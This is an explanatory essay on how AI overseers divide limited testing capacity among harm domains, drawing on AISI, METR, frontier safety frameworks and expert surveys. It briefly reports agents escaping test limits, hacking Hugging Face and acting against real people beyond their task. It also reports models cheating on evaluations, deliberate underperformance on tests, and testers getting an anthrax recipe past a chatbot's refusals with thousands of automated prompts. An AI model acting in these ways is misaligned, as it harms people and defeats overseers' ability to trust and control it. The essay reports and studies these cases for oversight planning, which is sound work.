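# Dividing scarce AI oversight among many possible harms

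## What has to be divided, and who divides it

AI oversight means finding out what harm AI systems could do or are already doing, and getting someone to act on the findings. Government institutes, regulators, independent testing organisations and AI companies each do part of this work. Much of their effort goes to general-purpose models, which can write software, answer medical questions and explain chemistry. These models can cause harm, or help someone else cause it, in many ways, and a test for one kind of harm is usually little use for detecting others. For example, confirming that a model won't help with a nerve agent shows almost nothing about whether it invents legal precedents.

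Because nobody can test for everything, *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) treats evaluation as an allocation problem. An organisation with a limited number of reviewers has to decide how many to assign to coding, medicine and law. Each of these is a harm domain, a category of possible harm that overseers treat as one item when they divide their effort. Biological misuse and fraud are typical examples.

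### Oversight capacity and its uses

Oversight capacity means the staff time, expertise, computing power, model access and legal authority available for evaluating, monitoring and investigating AI systems. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK's AI Security Institute trying to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. The chatbot refused their direct questions, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of equipment and a recipe. This required four people's time, computing power and, presumably, someone who knew enough microbiology to tell a working recipe from one that only looked plausible. Testing an unreleased model would also have required the developer's consent or a law compelling access.

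Overseers divide this capacity among testing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating reports. Testing before release means probing a model while its developer can still fix it or hold it back. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

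Monitoring in use means watching a model once people have it. Software scans conversations and actions for signs of misuse or malfunction, and staff look into whatever it flags. Developers do most of this, because the traffic runs through their servers. (Nobody can do it for a model that users download and run on their own machines.)

Investigating reports begins after something has gone wrong, or after someone says it has. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. The chair of the science committee asked the UK's AI minister, in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether the minister thought they were adequate. Investigators can only work on the cases that reach them,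 so the reporting rules matter as much as the number of investigators.

All this work draws on the same people. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several of the institute's teams then worked on tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests. Most evaluations could resume only around the start of October. During those weeks, investigating the incident and fixing its cause took capacity away from testing models.

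### The bodies that hold it

No one divides the whole. Each body divides its own share, and officials above it sometimes make the larger choices first.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and probably the best-resourced public body of its kind. It has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the department's annual report (DSIT 2026). Its director gave the same number of models in December in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont 2025), counting from the institute's founding in late 2023, which is somewhat more than one model a month. The institute says it has a budget of £66 million per financial year and priority use of a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. The £360 million that the New York Times mentions is presumably a total over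 several years.

AISI works mainly on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour, according to the same newspaper. The institute's own list also includes the strength of developers' safeguards, whether systems behave as their makers intend, how to control them if they don't, and whether they could copy themselves or do AI research unaided.

Ministers do some of the dividing before AISI's managers do theirs. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the UK government promised the institute a further £120 million, and in the same package gave £165 million to a biosecurity initiative and £130 million to two cyber-defence schemes. The biosecurity and cyber-defence money pays for detecting and resisting attacks rather than examining models, but in allocating it ministers still chose between harm domains.

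AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. It depends on companies' goodwill, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile that goodwill has become. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Its staff and budget did not change during that time, but its capacity to test new American models before release shrank drastically.

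The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. It was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of AISI's annual budget at the exchange rate of the time. When the department gave the centre that name in 2025, it told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The company Scale AI worked with the centre to build a benchmark for chemistry risk, which fits that brief. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers the benchmark's release in October.

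By then the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that its director left in July after three months and that the head of its parent agency stepped in. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) calls the centre "tiny" and adds that in November it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raises the question of who now sets its priorities. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise its funding.

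Unlike the other two, the EU AI Office has enforcement powers behind it. It is part of the European Commission and oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, concentrating on those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Since August 2026 the Act has let the Commission demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and fine the provider.

Outside evaluators fill some of the gaps. METR, a nonprofit, concentrates on the danger that humans lose control of AI systems. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) divides its work into assessing that risk, measuring the capabilities that could lead to it, and testing how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour. Evaluators like METR generally depend on the companies they examine for access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims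 about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies picked. "Entirely" is too strong, because AISI has published results of its own, though it too tests unreleased models only by agreement.

Developers' safety teams have the most say over what gets examined. They can examine a model during training, when no outsider sees it, and can read its traffic afterwards. Accounts differ on how much of this they share. AISI advertises "privileged access to their development approaches", while the New York Times found that AISI's researchers get no information about how the top models are trained. Each large developer sets its own testing priorities in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and describes what it does when it finds them.

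### Which parts are scarce

Money is the easiest resource to count, but it may not be the tightest constraint. AI can do a growing share of routine testing, and a bigger budget buys more of that testing almost immediately. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, it had an AI system read the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The thousands of automated prompts in the anthrax test save labour in the same way.

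METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. Somebody has to build those tasks, and skilled people have to do them first so that METR knows how long they take. Most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that rapid progress called for new ones. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Once a model is ahead of those people, an evaluator can no longer tell how far ahead it is by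 comparing it with them.

The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of keeping benchmarks up with AI progress. Having two people attempt each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting task design. If tasks must lengthen as fast as METR's time horizons, which double every 3.6 months, the cost of a set of the same size will double at that rate too. The supply of experts who can spend four working days on a test exercise surely won't grow that fast.

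Even the automated part costs more than it seems to. In a July 2026 briefing, AISI cautioned that a cyber evaluation means little unless one knows how much computing power it used, because cheap tests can make a model look less capable than it is (summarised in MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). "The most informative evaluations may be expensive," the institute wrote. An overseer who spreads computing power thinly over every domain could therefore get misleadingly reassuring results in all of them.

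Specialist judgement grows slowly because there are few specialists and the companies pay them better. AISI can offer up to £145,000 a year for roles below its senior leadership, and many of its staff have given up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Laboratory studies are also slow. To learn whether a chatbot's advice helps a novice carry out a biological procedure, researchers have to have novices attempt it in a laboratory and wait for cultures to grow, which takes just as long when the model has improved.

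Privileged access depends on somebody else's consent. In the GPT-5 evaluation, part of METR's confidence came from OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about whether the test results might mislead. Outside testing, however extensive, could not have supplied those answers. Legal authority depends on legislatures, which decide when to grant it.

Meanwhile, demand on the same few people is growing. In November 2026 the UK government offered AISI's expertise to AI companies and other countries, and said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri would also like the institute to help build a private testing industry, but they call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against stretching them too far. To do all of this, AISI would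 probably have to test some things less.

### What a unit of oversight buys

Choosing what to test less requires some measure of what the testing achieves. Safety engineers define risk by the probability and severity of harm, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adopts that definition for AI. Expected loss combines the two by multiplying each possible outcome's probability by its harm and adding up the results. Suppose some domain has a 1% chance this year of an accident costing £1 billion and a 10% chance of one costing £20 million. The expected loss is £10 million plus £2 million, or £12 million.

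An overseer should send the next examiner to the domain where they would reduce expected loss the most, which may not be the domain with the largest expected loss. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management helps to allocate resources by ranking efforts to reduce risk, which is different from ranking the risks themselves. These efforts can be ranked by marginal risk reduction, the fall in expected loss from one more unit of oversight in a domain. If L(x) is a domain's expected loss when it receives x units of oversight, the marginal risk reduction is L(x) − L(x + 1). Suppose another examiner would reduce the expected loss in the £12 million domain to £9 million, or in a second domain from £100 million to £99 million. The examiner should go to the first domain, where the reduction is £3 million rather than £1 million. The next examiner might be more useful in the second, since early effort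 tends to find the easiest problems.

Real oversight capacity does not come in uniform units. A virologist cannot replace a network engineer, and human reviewers, weaker AI models and automated tests all make different kinds of mistakes. Kim and colleagues list how to represent all three in one calculation as an unsolved problem.

The calculation also depends on the source of the harm. A non-adaptive hazard is a source of harm whose likelihood does not depend on where the overseer looks. If a medical transcription system sometimes drops the word "not" from a doctor's dictated notes, it does so equally often whether auditors are checking hospitals or banks. An adaptive threat observes or anticipates oversight and changes its behaviour in response. Fraudsters who use a chatbot to write scam messages will notice which requests get their accounts closed, then reword them or switch to a model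 with weaker monitoring. Fixing transcription errors lowers the expected loss by the harm those errors would have caused, but some of the fraud that auditors stop will reappear elsewhere. Analysts have long disagreed about how to model this displacement.

US homeland security officials faced a similar problem after the attacks of September 2001. They had to spread limited money and guards over airports, ports, bridges and stadiums, while possible attackers could see which sites were protected and choose another. The Federal Air Marshal Service, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport later planned patrols with the kind of mathematical model that Kim and colleagues propose for AI oversight.

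## Drawing up the list of harms

Before DHS officials could divide money among airports, bridges and stadiums, they needed a list of them. AI overseers need a list of harm domains, which is harder to draw up because harms don't divide naturally into separate units. Biological misuse could be one domain, several (known pathogens, new pathogens, toxins), or part of a larger "misuse" domain.

The choice of which harms to list matters because examiners rarely look for harms that aren't on the list. Ziosi and colleagues put scoping at the start of risk management because it determines which kinds of impact get attention and how people later measure success.

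### Long catalogues and short lists

The most thorough catalogue is probably *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an MIT-led database. It collects 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, including cyberattacks, fraud, overreliance on chatbots, worsening jobs, environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems themselves. A separate scheme sorts the same risks by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The researchers needed both schemes because no single one could accommodate entries as different in kind as "diffusion of responsibility" and "noisy training data".

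None of the 65 classifications covered all 24 subdomains. The most complete covered 19, and the average was eight. Some were narrow on purpose, but people who set out to classify AI risks evidently leave most of them out. How often a risk appears is also a poor measure of how serious it is. Only 5% of the documents mention harms from many AI systems interacting, which may be because few people had thought about them yet.

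Developers and legislators work from much shorter lists. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) with three legal documents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shares a row with SB 53 because legislators amended it to follow California's definition closely. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

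| List | Domains | Standard for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Five criteria, including thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Existential threats, fundamental destabilisation of global systems and harms of similar severity |
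| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Domains where early research suggests that significant or severe risks are most likely |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Risks specific to the most capable models, with a significant impact on the EU market and able to spread at scale |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without human oversight; a model evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |

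OpenAI gives the most explicit criteria for adding a domain to its list. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible causal path to the harm. The harm must be severe, as defined in the table, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 because it didn't meet these criteria, and said that many persuasion problems need society-wide solutions.

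Capabilities that fall short but still worry OpenAI go on a separate research list. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. The company was still applying it at the start of September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the highest cybersecurity threshold.

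Anthropic deliberately keeps its list short and leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. The threshold for automated research mentions energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. None of the four thresholds is for cyberattacks, although Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026 because of that danger. A company can evidently test for more harms than it lists, but its published commitments apply to the harms on the list. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, for example, that at the chemical and biological thresholds Anthropic commits to maintain access controls and software that screens requests, whatever its competitors do.

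The clearest disagreement is over manipulation, which Google DeepMind and the EU include and the other two companies don't. But OpenAI (2026) covers it in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, written to explain how the company meets the European and Californian rules.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what twelve developers' policies have in common, starting with capability thresholds. This approach can't reveal a harm that all twelve leave out, but the MIT taxonomy offers a rough check. OpenAI's three tracked categories fit almost entirely into two of the taxonomy's 24 subdomains, one for cyberattacks and weapons and one for dangerous capabilities. Everything in the table fits into about five subdomains. Discrimination, privacy, overreliance, jobs and the environment are all missing from the table, and developers cover them in other policies or not at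 all.

### What a short list gains and loses

The main argument for a short list is that it allows deeper testing. If AISI is right that low-budget cyber tests understate what a model can do, an overseer who spreads one budget over 24 subdomains could get 24 results that are reassuring but nearly worthless. Severity also favors a short list, since a single engineered pandemic could do more harm than decades of chatbot errors. OpenAI defends its high bar as a way to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size. Measurability is a reasonable criterion too, since there is little point in running a test that can't detect the harm.

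These criteria exclude harms based on how they occur as well as how large they are. Suppose ten million people each lose $1,000 a year to scams written by AI. The total is $10 billion, ten times the damage threshold in SB 53, but SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, and these are ten million separate ones. The total is also too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and much of it wouldn't be net new, because scammers were already operating without chatbots in 2021. Overreliance on AI advice builds up over years, and people could in principle correct it, so it is neither immediate nor irremediable. Each exclusion is defensible on its own, but together they remove nearly every harm that is diffuse, social or slow.

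After that, the gap tends to go unnoticed. Nobody tests the domain, so no alarming results come in, and their absence looks like a reason not to test it. Ziosi and colleagues similarly warn that an area with few entries in their survey of unsolved problems in AI risk management isn't necessarily in good shape, because researchers may not understand it well enough to say what is wrong.

Deep testing before release needs a short list, so a sensible compromise is to use one there and a longer list for monitoring and investigating reports, where putting a complaint into one of 24 categories takes very little effort. According to the repository's sources, 62% of the risks arise after deployment and only 13% before it, which gives some support to this approach.

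### How the list moves the budget

An overseer with four domains and no good estimates might give each domain 25% of the budget. Suppose the overseer then splits biological misuse into misuse by amateurs and misuse by experts, because the two are quite different problems. Each of the five domains now gets 20%, so the share for biological misuse rises from 25% to 40% and the combined share for the other three falls from 75% to 60%, although none of the dangers has changed. In general, splitting one of n domains into k parts gives those parts a combined k/(n + k − 1) of an equally shared budget, so a three-way split would have given biological misuse half the budget.

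Real lists differ by at least this much. If effort were divided equally among the items on each list (a crude assumption), chemical and biological weapons would get half of Anthropic's effort, because two of its four thresholds concern them. They would get a third of OpenAI's and at most a quarter of Google DeepMind's. Under the 24 MIT subdomains, they would share about 4% with cyberattacks.

An overseer who sends each examiner wherever the marginal risk reduction is largest avoids this problem, since a new label doesn't change what the examiner would find. The distortion comes from rules that count entries, such as a guaranteed minimum for each domain. If an overseer has ten examiners and must put at least two in each of four domains, two are left to send where they are most useful. If one domain is then split in two, the minimums take all ten. Scoring can cause a similar distortion. If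 experts rate every domain, as they have rated the MIT subdomains, both halves of a frightening domain may get the score that the whole would have got.

Overlapping categories can inflate a domain even if nobody has split it. The MIT taxonomy has one subdomain for people who use AI in cyberattacks or weapons development and another for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which include hacking and weapons development. A criminal's use of a model to write malware fits both. Suppose the expected losses from such hacking and from fraud are £10 million each. If an analyst counts the hacking in full under both subdomains, the total comes to £30 million, and a budget proportional to expected loss gives hacking two thirds instead of half.

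The remedy is to write down specific scenarios (who does what, with which system, to whom) and assign each to only one domain. This doesn't quite work for capabilities that make other dangers worse. A model that deliberately does badly on tests makes the results in every domain unreliable, but the resulting deaths or losses are already counted under biology, cyberattacks and so on. OpenAI keeps this capability off its tracked list and treats it as a reason to change how it tests, for example by assuming that the model could do considerably better than it did. That work still needs its own staff, but the overseer shouldn't count the expected loss a second time.

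### The National Asset Database

When dozens of officials draw up one list without agreeing on what counts as an entry, the list can grow very long, as it did at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In the summer of 2003, DHS picked 160 sites whose loss would have national consequences. After Congress pressed it for a prioritised list, it expanded the 160 to 1,849, then asked the states for more. By January 2006 the database had 77,069 entries. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) explains how it grew.

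The department's first request, in 2003, told states to consider anything whose loss would be catastrophic and named some types of facility, but gave little other guidance. State officials were later surprised to learn that their answers had gone into a national database, and one wanted the whole batch deleted. The second request, in July 2004, was better because it included numerical thresholds, such as more than 225,000 barrels a day for refineries. But DHS kept the criteria general, encouraged states to send anything they thought important, and added every asset they sent to the database.

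They sent a petting zoo, a bean festival, the Mule Day Parade, a casket company and a doughnut shop. Only 399 of the 3,773 malls in the database met the department's size criterion.

The inconsistencies between states were probably worse than the odd entries. Indiana listed 8,591 assets, 50% more than New York. New York had only 2% of the listed banking and finance assets, ranking it between North Dakota and Missouri. California entered the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system as one item, while New York entered 739 separate stations. Counting entries would have made New York's trains 739 times as important as the Bay Area's. Despite its length, the list also had gaps. Florida left out schools that serve as shelters in natural disasters, while Virginia listed 2,126 schools.

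DHS replied that its critics had misunderstood what the database was for. It said the database was an inventory from which officials could draw different lists for different purposes, and that a single definitive ranking was "neither possible nor useful". The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* reports the same defence, and adds that DHS had a separate list of about 2,200 assets it considered critical. A department official said that the database supported decisions about grants but did not determine them.

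This defence is about half right. An inventory should be long, and including a petting zoo doesn't mean anyone thought it critical. But the DHS Office of Inspector General pointed out that analysts would have to filter out the same irrelevant entries for every new analysis, and that such entries undercut confidence in the rest. Grant managers made little use of the database in 2005 because they didn't know it well enough or didn't trust it. They used it more in 2006, though 33,419 entries still had no judgement of national significance.

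The MIT repository is an inventory in this sense, and a company's framework is a working list. DHS ran into trouble because it had no written rule for getting from one to the other. States had reason to list many assets if they expected money to follow, and the Inspector General found evidence of submissions made for reasons other than how critical an asset was. But an AI developer has reason to list too few domains, because each one it adds requires more testing and safeguards.

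### Tests for a usable list

A simple way to test the domains is to have two people separately sort the same fifty past incidents into them. If they often disagree, the domains overlap or their definitions are too loose. DHS would probably have learned from a similar trial with two or three states that some would enter a transit system and others would enter its stations.

A domain should be listed separately if it needs different experts, tests or responses from related domains. OpenAI's division of what it used to call "model autonomy" meets this standard. It made self-improvement a tracked category, separate from long-range autonomy and from a model's ability to copy itself and survive, because the danger and the evaluations are distinct. To check whether such a split has distorted the budget, the overseer can merge the new domains on paper and rerun the allocation. If their combined share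 changes much, the allocation depends on how many entries the original domain is split into.

Whoever draws up the list should explain each exclusion and say who will handle the excluded harm. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list, it gave its reasons and named the policies and misuse investigations that would deal with it instead. Readers who disagree with the decision can still tell who is responsible for persuasion.

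The list also needs a place for harms that nobody has named. Slattery and colleagues built their taxonomy by trying to fit each risk into an existing scheme and changing the scheme when a risk didn't fit. They repeat this process as new classifications appear. The taxonomy began with 23 subdomains, and they later added a 24th for harms from interacting AI systems. Google DeepMind has also committed to keep looking for domains beyond its four.

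But an "other" category does little good without staff. The danger in the 2026 testing incidents at OpenAI and AISI came from the testing itself. No list in the table has a separate entry for that, though the incidents could be filed under loss of control. An overseer that keeps, say, one examiner in ten unassigned could start work on the next unexpected harm without stopping as much other work as AISI did.

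## Estimating likelihood and severity

After listing the domains, an overseer has to estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Motor insurers can estimate both from records of millions of crashes. AI overseers have only a few years of records, mostly about systems that developers have since replaced, and no recorded cases of the worst harms. So they combine incident counts with forecasts, structured surveys of experts, and models that break a harm into steps and estimate each one.

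### What incident counts can show

Incident counts work best for harms that are frequent and visible, such as fraud. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that policymakers who rely on existing evidence will neglect harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent. Companies also choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.

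A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster. A shuttle with a 28% chance of failing on each flight would still get through nine flights about 5% of the time, so nine successes could hardly rule out a failure rate that high. By the same calculation, three years without an AI-assisted pandemic can't rule out an annual probability of 60%. Nobody thinks the probability is anywhere near that high, but the three-year record isn't the reason.

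### Asking people instead

In forecasting tournaments, people answer precise questions, and organisers score the answers once the outcomes are known. Participants include "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. This works well for questions that resolve soon and often. For very rare events, organisers can hardly use scores to tell good forecasters from bad ones. The usual measure, the Brier score, penalises the squared gap between forecast and outcome. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.35% scores only about 0.00001 worse than a forecast of 0.01%, although it rates the event 35 times as likely.

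Structured expert elicitation collects estimates from specialists, who may know more about the subject but have usually never had their predictions scored. In the Delphi method, experts answer privately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. Anonymity keeps senior people from swaying the rest, and repeated rounds clear up disagreements caused by different readings of the question.

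### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to compare the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

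The experts considered the five years to late 2030 and first assumed that organisations and governments would add no new measures against AI risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Severe" went up to a million deaths or $10 billion in financial losses. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the same scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

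The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity. The bracketed figures are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Experts in the domain | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% [16.9, 26.4] |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% [12.0, 21.6] |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% [15.1, 27.5] |
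| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% [12.1, 24.8] |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% [8.9, 18.1] |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems. Saeri and colleagues accept that the categories "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" overlap, as they do in the MIT taxonomy.

Mean severity is a poor guide to expected loss, because each severity level covers losses many times larger than the level below. Suppose one risk is certain to cause "substantial" losses, which means at most $100 million, and another is equally likely to be negligible or catastrophic. Both have a mean severity of 3, but the expected loss from the second is at least $50 billion, which is at least 500 times as much. The chance of catastrophe is probably more useful than mean severity for dividing a budget.

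### How firm the ranking is

The top five scores are within 0.05 points of each other on a five-point scale. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe instead moves competitive dynamics from joint first to fourth.

The intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap between 16.9% and 18.1%, but two estimates can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. If the errors are bell-shaped and independent, which is only roughly true because some people rated several risks, there is about a 45% chance that the wider pool of such experts would put weapons and cyberattacks above dangerous capabilities. The chance is about 20% for power centralisation, 8% for competitive dynamics and less than 1% for false information. So the survey gives decent evidence that experts worry more about catastrophe from dangerous capabilities than from false information, but almost no evidence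 about which risk worries them most.

The ranking also depends on the question asked. Saeri and colleagues also showed every expert all 24 risks and asked which three concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27% of experts, followed by power centralisation with 24%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have picked vivid risks from outside their own field, or cared about harms that the severity scale didn't capture. The second explanation seems plausible for overreliance, because the scale covered ten areas of harm, including property, privacy and democratic norms, but had none for emotional dependence or lost skills.

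### What mitigation would change

The experts then rated the same risks assuming that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address them. Mean severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities, to 12%, and by the same amount for competitive dynamics, to 7%. For weapons and cyberattacks, it fell by nine points, to 12%. It also stayed above 10% for environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and power centralisation (11%), and it did not fall below 5% for any risk.

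Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the biggest drops as the places where oversight would achieve most, because their design can't separate three explanations. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, they may know of mitigations already under way, or the highest figures may have had more room to fall. If room to fall were the only reason, one might expect the risks to shrink by similar proportions. The figure for competitive dynamics fell by about 60% and the figure for power centralisation by about 40%. This suggests that something else contributed, but only weakly, because the intervals are so wide.

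The scenario also didn't specify the policies, so one expert may have pictured mandatory licensing and another a few voluntary tests. And it changed everything at once; the experts weren't asked what one more examiner would achieve, which is what an overseer wants to know.

### Why tournament forecasts are so much lower

Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, far lower than the roughly 5% to 20% for each separate risk in their own Delphi study. But one of those tournaments required around 800 million deaths for a catastrophe, 800 times the Delphi threshold, and financial losses alone could also meet the Delphi definition.

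A stricter definition could account for a gap of this size. If the chance of an event that kills at least N people is inversely proportional to the square root of N, an event 800 times as deadly is about 28 times less likely, so a 20% probability becomes 0.7%. If the chance is inversely proportional to N itself, 20% becomes 0.025%. The tournament figures span about the same range. Nobody knows which curve is right for AI, so this shows only that the two sets of forecasts needn't contradict each other.

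The forecasters probably differ too. Earlier research found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but by that standard 2% and 20% would count as consistent.

### Building an estimate from steps

Analysts can break the question of how likely a catastrophe is into smaller questions and combine the answers. Few have tried this for AI. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) outlines just two approaches. The most developed example of either is probably *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), in which Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative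 AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by criminal groups of about ten people. The researchers first assumed that AI gives attackers no useful help. They divided an attack into stages and estimated the chance of success at each, using published data and an expert reviewer's input.

| Stage | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
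|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact | 80% | 60–90% |

Each estimate assumes the attackers got through the previous stage, and an attack fails if any stage fails. Multiplying the best estimates gives a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds. The model includes ten such groups, each making 200 attempts per year, and a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. The annual loss is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

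Small improvements compound quickly in a chain like this. If AI raised the chance of success at every stage by a tenth (from 60% to 66%, for example), the chance of completing an attack would rise from 6.4% to about 15%. An evaluator who tested each stage separately might not find any single change alarming.

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers ordered the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each set. For each chosen task, they asked experts to imagine attackers with an AI system that could solve that task and all easier ones, then to estimate each part of the model again. For instance, an expert might estimate that initial access would succeed 60% of the time without AI and 75% with a system that could solve the hardest task.

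Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 people approached, made these estimates for the ransomware model. Each gave up to 50, with a best guess, a low value, a high value and a confidence level for every one. This was too much work to repeat for the other eight models, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts instead. They turned all the answers into probability distributions and sampled from them 100,000 times to produce a range of possible losses.

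With the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' answers for the ransomware model gave an annual loss between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a nearly 200-fold range. The most likely value was about $103 million. Comparing this with the earlier $102 million doesn't show whether AI made a difference, because the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the $102 million is a simple product of best guesses. For an AI system that could solve all the chosen tasks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. This case is probably more relevant after a year of rapid progress.

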